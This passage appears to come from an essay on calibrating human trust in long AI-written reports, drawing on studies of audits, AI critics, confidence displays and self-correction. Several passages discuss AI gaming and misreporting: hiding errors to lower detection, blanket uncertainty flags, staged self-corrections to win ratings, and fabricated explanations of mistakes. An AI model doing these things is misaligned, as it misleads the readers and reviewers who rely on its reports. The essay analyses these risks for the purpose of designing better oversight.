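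It would take less work to audit a few reports completely and judge the system by the number of errors found. In 50 audited reports averaging 100 claims each, an error rate of 1% means about 50 wrong claims and a rate of 0.5% means about 25, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. This count doesn't depend on how easily ordinary readers notice the errors. But specialists miss errors too, as the experts in the study by Huang and colleagues did, so auditors have to look up the evidence as well as read carefully.

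The audited claims also have to be chosen at random. The benchmark judge that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied used only two or three criteria per paper to test whether numbers matched the agent's records. It rated the Opus 5.5 agent highly on those criteria. A separate program that checked every number could confirm only 14% of that agent's numbers, compared with 76% and 63% for the two OpenAI agents. The program fails to confirm many sound numbers, so 14% is a lower limit. The researchers hypothesize that the agent reported its headline numbers correctly but left many of the others hard to trace. If so, a judge who checks only the headline numbers would accept papers without learning much about the rest.

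Another remedy is to penalize an error less if the report discloses it, for instance by marking the revenue figure as uncertain. Rejecting the whole output penalizes disclosure instead. A report that discloses a wrong figure always fails, while one that leaves the error undisclosed fails only if the reader notices it, which happens 40% of the time in the example.

Disclosing an error benefits a system only if the penalty for a disclosed error is smaller than the full penalty, which applies when someone finds an undisclosed error, multiplied by the detection rate. With a detection rate of 40%, the penalty for a disclosed error must be less than 40% of the full penalty, and with a rate of 10%, less than 10%. Lighter penalties for disclosed errors therefore work best alongside audits, which raise the detection rate. If disclosed errors carried no penalty, a system could avoid penalties by marking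 every claim as uncertain. A small penalty for each warning attached to a correct claim would discourage this and keep the warnings informative.

### Unverified claims and false claims

A strict rule does more damage if the reviewer counts every claim they can't confirm as an error. The program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built shows how often this would be a mistake. It tries to match each number in a paper to the result files the agent saved during its experiments. Large files contain thousands of numbers, so a number can match by chance. The program therefore also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the files, and repeats the test with slightly altered values to see whether a wrong number would have matched equally well.

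For example, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749. The files contained 0.87487 under a label for the same quantity, so the program certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That number appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a setting the agent had chosen, not a result. The program did not certify that claim, and human annotators agreed that the number did not belong to the result described.

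Annotators judged 211 claims without seeing the program's verdicts. Of the 85 that the program had certified, 78 (92%) matched the right result. But the researchers estimate that most of the uncertified claims matched too, 57% in one sample of papers and 72% in the other. Treating "not verified" as "false" would therefore have been wrong more often than right. Rejecting every paper that contained an uncertified number would have meant rejecting nearly all of them, since about a quarter of even the best agent's numbers were uncertified.

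Of the 53 unsupported claims, which annotators could not trace to the right result, 47 gave a number that was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, such as a single run's result presented as an average. The other six numbers were not in the files, though the agent may have calculated some of them while writing and never saved them. Misattributed numbers are still wrong as reported, but a reader who assumes the agent invented them will doubt the experiments themselves. It is better to check how the agent copied results into the paper.

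Alfaqeeh and colleagues warn that treating unverified claims as false encourages people to reject sound work. Their study shows how much sound work such rejection would discard, but not how often it happens, because they measured the program's verdicts rather than readers' responses to them. Matching a number to a file also can't show that the experiment behind it was good.

### Labelling the first wrong step

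Rejecting a 100-step proof records only that at least one step is wrong. If the reviewer instead reports that the first mistake is in step 40, the developers also learn that the first 39 steps are sound. This takes the reviewer no extra time because they have already found the error.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a model to judge solutions to competition mathematics problems. The researchers trained one model to score each step, using about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions. The labellers stopped at the first wrong step in each solution. The researchers trained another model only on whether the final answer was right. When each model picked the best of many attempts at a problem, the one trained on steps chose a correct solution 78% of the time, against 72% for the one trained on final answers. The comparison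 is imperfect because the two models had different training data, but a smaller experiment that controlled for this also favoured step labels.

Stopping at the first error makes sense for a proof, where later steps may rely on the false one. In the company report, it would leave everything after the wrong revenue figure unlabelled, including claims that don't depend on revenue. The reviewer of a report needs to label every claim they have checked.

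Unlike whole-output rejection, finer feedback lets a reviewer keep the sound parts of a report and score a report with forty errors below a report with one. If the score also rewards correct claims or coverage, longer reports are no longer penalised for their length. But finer feedback does not remove the incentive to hide errors. A reviewer who deducts a point for each error they find will deduct n × e × d points on average, where n is the number of claims, e is the error rate and d is the detection rate. Halving the detection rate therefore still improves the system's score as much as halving the error rate. Claim-level grading reduces this incentive only to the extent that looking for evidence on every claim helps the reviewer find more errors.

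### AI critics and human reviewers

An AI critic, a second model that points out flaws to a person, can help a reviewer catch more errors with little extra effort. The gain may be large, since the experts in the study by Huang and colleagues did much better when they had specific objections to assess.

The benefit of detecting more errors depends on what the reviewer does with them. Suppose reports contain 100 claims each, 1% of claims are wrong, and a critic raises the share of errors the reviewer finds from 40% to 80%. If the reviewer corrects the errors they find, the average number left in each report falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If they instead reject any report in which they find an error, the share of reports they accept falls from 67% to 45%, even though the reports are as good as before.

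Critics also raise false alarms. If a critic wrongly objects to just 1% of correct claims, it will raise at least one objection to 63% of flawless 100-claim reports. Under whole-output rejection, a reviewer who took every objection at face value would reject all of those reports, while one who looked into each objection first would make only about one unnecessary check per report.

Critics also make the opposite mistake, accepting numbers they should reject. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence the human annotators had seen and asked it whether each number matched the right result. It accepted 95% of the numbers that did, but also 19 of the 53 that did not (36%). The simpler matching program accepted only seven of those 53, but it also failed to certify about half of the correctly matched numbers.

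The program and the language model worked better together. On 129 claims that the researchers had not used to adjust either method, both accepted the same 52 numbers, and 51 were right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the program certify what it can and the language model then sort the remaining claims for a person to review.

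## Model behaviours that could calibrate trust

Developers can also change how the system writes its reports, so that readers can tell more easily which claims to believe.

A change in model behaviour should be judged by whether it helps readers tell right claims from wrong ones, measured by the gap between the share of right claims they accept and the share of wrong claims they accept. If a stern warning on the first page lowers these shares from 90% and 60% to 70% and 40%, readers trust the report less, but the gap is still 30 percentage points.

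### Correcting its own mistake

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tested whether it matters who corrects a chatbot's mistake. They recruited 120 people to make small talk with Drew, a friendly chatbot, about things like favourite dishes. Drew then told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got the correction from Drew, from a web page or from a second chatbot, Dr. Kerry, which the researchers presented as an expert.

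Belief in the false statement fell by about the same amount in all three groups (2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale), but people rated Drew as more trustworthy when it corrected itself (5.59 on average) than when Dr. Kerry (4.79) or the web page (4.76) made the correction. Ratings of its expertise showed nearly the same pattern. The test statistics imply that the analysis covered 102 people, so the 0.8-point gap could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 1.4.

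Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction was the only method that did not damage Drew's credibility. But they report no ratings from before the error and no comparison group in which Drew made no error, so trust may have fallen in all three groups, but least when Drew corrected itself.

Drew's higher rating didn't reflect a better chatbot, since all three groups talked to the same one and the researchers had decided in advance who would correct it. One participant inferred that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", though nothing in the conversation had shown this. Participants didn't go on to judge a mix of true and false statements from Drew, so we don't know whether the correction affected how well they could tell the two apart.

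Outside an experiment, self-correction can be evidence of care, provided that careful systems do it more often than careless ones. In the earlier example, a reader checked one random claim, found it wrong and put the chance of a careless report at 69%. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful system corrects such an error unprompted 60% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. The chance of carelessness would then be 43% if the system had corrected this error itself and 82% if it had not. The correction should therefore restore some trust, but 43% is still far above the 10% that the reader started with.

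A correction has to be unprompted to help users calibrate their trust. Once a user has pointed out a mistake, a careless system can apologise and change the figure as easily as a careful one, so a prompted correction is weak evidence about the other 99 claims.

People may also give too much credit for self-correction. Sen and Lee cite earlier work by Bluvstein and colleagues, who found that people judged agents that corrected their own errors to be more capable than agents that made none. A developer who cared only about ratings could exploit this by having a system make small mistakes and fix them.

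### Sources, explanations and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants answered hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A made-up LLM called Theta gave each participant equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, and some with both or neither.

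| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The gap starts out negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more of Theta's answers, right or wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, but that difference could be due to chance. With sources, people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Even so, participants who had only sources got about 53% of the questions right, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

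Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, so a list of links can reassure readers who never open them.

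The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which readers can't take for granted. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit and Laban, 2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across AI search engines and research agents. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that, in research reports from 14 models, the links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measures. It got worse when the agents searched more. A reader who opens a link and sees a page on the right topic may well stop before checking whether the page supports the claim. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform, yet mostly reported high satisfaction.

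Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One was for the answer that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, but it put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Because only three explanations were contradictory, the gap may partly be due to differences between the questions.

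A system can report contradictions that it can't resolve. If page 4 of a report gives revenue as $120 million and page 31 implies $100 million, a note citing both pages shows the reader where to look. Changing page 31 to match page 4 would make the report read better but remove the best clue to the error. Kim and colleagues warn that readers may not notice contradictions in long or technical answers, so such a note would be most useful in long reports.

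### Marking the doubtful parts

A system can also show its confidence in the whole answer, in each step of its reasoning or in each word. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared all three. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, four of which were wrong.

People who saw no confidence information accepted 83% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones. Those who saw uncertain words shaded red accepted 89% and 57%, so the shading made people agree with the AI more without making them better at telling when it was wrong. People who saw one overall score accepted 77% and 55%. The gap between right and wrong answers was smaller in this group, but the differences in gap size between groups could be due to chance. None of the three displays improved accuracy. The answers and scores came from GPT-4o mini, a small and now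 old model, and such scores are often high even for wrong answers, so better scores might have helped more.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores can't show which of several claims with the same score are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust but, for this reason, did not improve their decisions. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), rewording a request for a model's confidence, without changing the meaning, can also change the score enough to reverse a decision based on a cut-off, even when the model's answer stays the same.

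Readers don't agree on what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to.

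The same team then ran an experiment in which 5,151 adults in the United States each judged one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, shown with one of several displays of confidence or sources, or with none. The displays slightly changed first impressions, but this effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. This suggests that a "low confidence" label on the revenue figure would do little to protect the system's reputation after a reader finds the error. People in the interviews had expected to be more forgiving of a wrong answer if the chatbot had warned them. But participants in the experiment saw only one answer each, so they couldn't learn whether the chatbot's warnings were usually right.

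Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, studied a task closer to checking a long report. They asked 18 people to check two long AI-written texts before passing them to an imaginary teammate, with only five checks allowed per text. In one text, every sentence had a label showing low, medium or high support. For the other, the U-Lens tool listed doubtful passages in order of priority, explained how each might be wrong and suggested a way to check it.

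Participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages with no error when they had the sentence labels, compared with 0.13 when they had U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and left clearer notes for the teammate. Their verdicts on the passages they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. So U-Lens made people better at choosing what to check, but not clearly better at judging it. The study also left out texts that were nearly free of errors. In a report with only one or two wrong claims, more of the passages on such a list would be false alarms.

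A list of doubtful passages can also make readers careless about everything else. Six of the 18 participants worried that the tool fragmented their reading, and one admitted, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully". *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents another method for marking uncertain passages, also warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Some of these methods generate several answers to the same question and mark the places where they differ. If the system reads revenue from the wrong column every time, all the answers will give the same wrong figure, such as $120 million, and it will not be marked.

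### A statement of checks or a blanket warning

A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to all 100 claims, so it can help readers tell correct claims from incorrect ones only if it prompts them to check. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, a standard warning made no difference to how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. More specific information looked more promising. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, describing where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

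Some people resent general warnings to check AI-generated work. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the roughly 990 people whose answers it analysed, 630 expected the colleague to have read and verified the work, and 48 said senders should state what they had checked. Fourteen objected to labels that asked the recipient to verify the work. One wrote that it was "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

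Only fourteen people (1.4%) made this complaint, but their answers were open-ended, and more people might have agreed if asked about such labels directly. The complaint is also about colleagues who skipped a check they could have done, and readers may mind less when the warning comes from a machine.

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that AI-supported work come with a summary stating who is accountable for it, what the AI contributed, who checked what, which questions remain open, and what action is requested. They do not report testing this design. For the 100-claim report, part of the summary might read: "The system compared 40 financial figures with the annual filing. Nobody has checked the other 60 claims, most of which come from news articles." A reader with an hour for checking would then know to use it on those 60 claims.

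This statement helps readers tell reliable claims from unreliable ones only if the 40 checked figures are more reliable than the other claims. Readers also usually can't see whether the system did the checks it claims to have done. Giving the page of the filing for each figure helps, because readers can then repeat a few of the checks.

### Leaving a gap instead of guessing

When a system lacks good evidence for a claim, it can mark the gap instead of guessing. Suppose it has solid evidence for 90 of the 100 claims and would guess the other ten, getting three of them right. If it guesses, the report has 93 right claims and seven wrong ones. If it marks the ten gaps instead, the reader loses three right claims but doesn't have to find seven errors.

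Leaving out claims makes the rest of a report more reliable only if the model omits claims that are more likely to be wrong than the ones it keeps.

To leave gaps in the right places, the system needs a separate confidence score for each claim. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model splits an answer into short claims, and a second model or a web search assesses each one. The scores, from 0 to 1, can help decide whether to accept the answer, reject it, look for more evidence or pass it to a person. When a score is low, the system can look for the missing document before leaving a gap.

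The method can also combine the scores into a single score for the whole answer, by taking their average or the lowest one. If 99 claims score 0.99 and one scores 0.30, the average is 0.98, which hides the doubtful claim. The lowest score is 0.30, and rejecting the report on that basis would discard 99 claims that look sound. It is better to keep the scores separate and omit or investigate only the doubtful claim.

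The system also has to make gaps visible. Park and colleagues found that people often failed to notice a missing step in an AI's reasoning, so a report that leaves out customer losses without saying so may look complete. The system should write something like "The filing does not include the number of customers who cancelled, and I found no reliable figure in two searches". Blanchard and colleagues list cues that have changed people's behaviour, including explicit statements that no data exist, but they doubt that an organisation's AI adviser would volunteer such a statement.

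Human ratings may also discourage models from admitting what they don't know. In a 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers marked responses down more for refusing a reasonable request than for factual errors. A model trained on ratings like these could learn to guess confidently rather than acknowledge a gap.

### Sections that can fail separately

Someone who finds a wrong revenue figure has to work out which other claims used it. The system can make this easier by putting all the figures it took from documents in one table, with a label and a source for each. If revenue is A1 and profit is A2, the report can give the profit margin as "A2 divided by A1". If A1 is wrong, the reader can search for every use of A1, set those claims aside and keep the rest.

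In principle, this improves discrimination more directly than any general change in trust, because one known error leads the reader to others. But we don't know how well it works with readers of long reports, and the closest evidence suggests a risk. One group in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues saw each answer as a diagram, with a central claim linked to arguments for and against it and a confidence score for each part. These participants clicked on the answer's links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no confidence information. They also searched the web less and were no more accurate. The diagram may have made the answer look so easy to inspect that people saw less need to check it against other sources.

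Labels like A1 also don't reveal errors with a common cause, such as two unrelated figures copied from the same wrong column. To catch these, the reader has to check the other figures from the same source as well as every figure based on A1.

### Letting the reader adjust the output

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it over their own judgement, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

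The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In another experiment, 71% of participants chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by five or ten percentiles, 68% when they could adjust them by only two, and 47% when they could not adjust them at all.

Letting people adjust the forecasts also made them more tolerant of errors. In another experiment, participants made ten forecasts using the model and then learned how far off their forecasts had been. Only those who had not been allowed to change the model's forecasts became significantly less satisfied with the method and less confident in it. For the next ten forecasts, 30% of those who had been allowed to make changes chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not.

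In that second round, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles missed by 17.9 on average, and people who used the forecasts untouched missed by 18.2. The difference could be due to chance, so the adjustments apparently did little good or harm. Those who relied only on their own judgement missed by 24.5. The option to adjust helped mainly because it got people to use a model that forecast better than they did, not because they could spot its mistakes. With a worse model, the same option might keep people using it when they should stop.

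Editing a report is different, because the reader may have information that the system lacks. A reader who knows that revenue was $100 million can enter the right figure, and a report with labelled inputs could then recalculate the margin and the valuation. This corrects the claims that depend on revenue but gives the reader no new information about the others, although fixing one figure may make the reader feel more confident in the whole report.

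### A correction note for the 100-claim report

Suppose the reader tells the system that the revenue figure is wrong. The system could apologise, change $120 million to $100 million and remind the reader to verify important information. The report would then have the right revenue, but it would still have the wrong profit margin and a recommendation to buy the shares based on the old valuation. A more useful response would be a note like this:

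> This report gave last year's revenue as $120 million, but it was $100 million (annual filing, page 42). The table on that page shows last year's results next to this year's forecasts, and the system copied the forecast. The error affected four claims: revenue grew by 25%, not 50%; the profit margin was 12%, not 10%; the estimated value of the company is $200 million, not $240 million; and the report no longer recommends buying the shares, because the company's market value of $220 million is above the new estimate. The system then compared the nine other figures from the table with the filing. Eight were right. Capital spending was $6 million, not $9 million, for the same reason, and no other claim uses that figure. A separate program picked ten of the remaining 86 claims at random, and the system compared them with their original sources. All ten were right. The system has not rechecked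 the other 76 claims, which are in the attached list, and no person has reviewed this correction.

The note lets the reader trust some claims more than others. The 14 claims that came from the table or used the wrong revenue have been corrected or rechecked, as have the ten from the random sample. The reader also knows which 76 claims still need checking. Anyone can test the explanation by opening page 42 and looking for $120 million in the forecast column.

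If that column doesn't contain $120 million, the system may have made up the explanation. Language models can write a plausible account of a mistake without any record of how it happened. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites research in which users trusted responses equally whether or not the explanations reflected how the model reached its answer. A false explanation would be harmful here because it would persuade the reader that the problem was limited to one table.

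An incomplete list would also mislead. If the note corrected the growth rate and the margin but left out the recommendation, the reader could reasonably assume that the system had rechecked the recommendation and that it still held.

The system should also say "rechecked" only if it opened the sources. If it only reread its own report, or asked itself the same questions again, it could easily repeat its mistakes and count them as confirmed.

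Even an accurate note can make readers too confident, as Drew's self-correction may have done. In the earlier example of careful and careless reports, the wrong revenue figure raised the chance that the report was careless to 69%. If ten claims were picked at random and all were right, that chance would fall to about 21%, and the reader should still expect about four of the 76 unchecked claims to be wrong. (The capital spending error changes these figures little, because it has the same cause as the revenue error.) But if the system had picked ten claims it was already sure of, they would probably have been right even in a careless report, so the chance of carelessness would stay close to 69% and the reader should expect about 11 of the 76 to be wrong.
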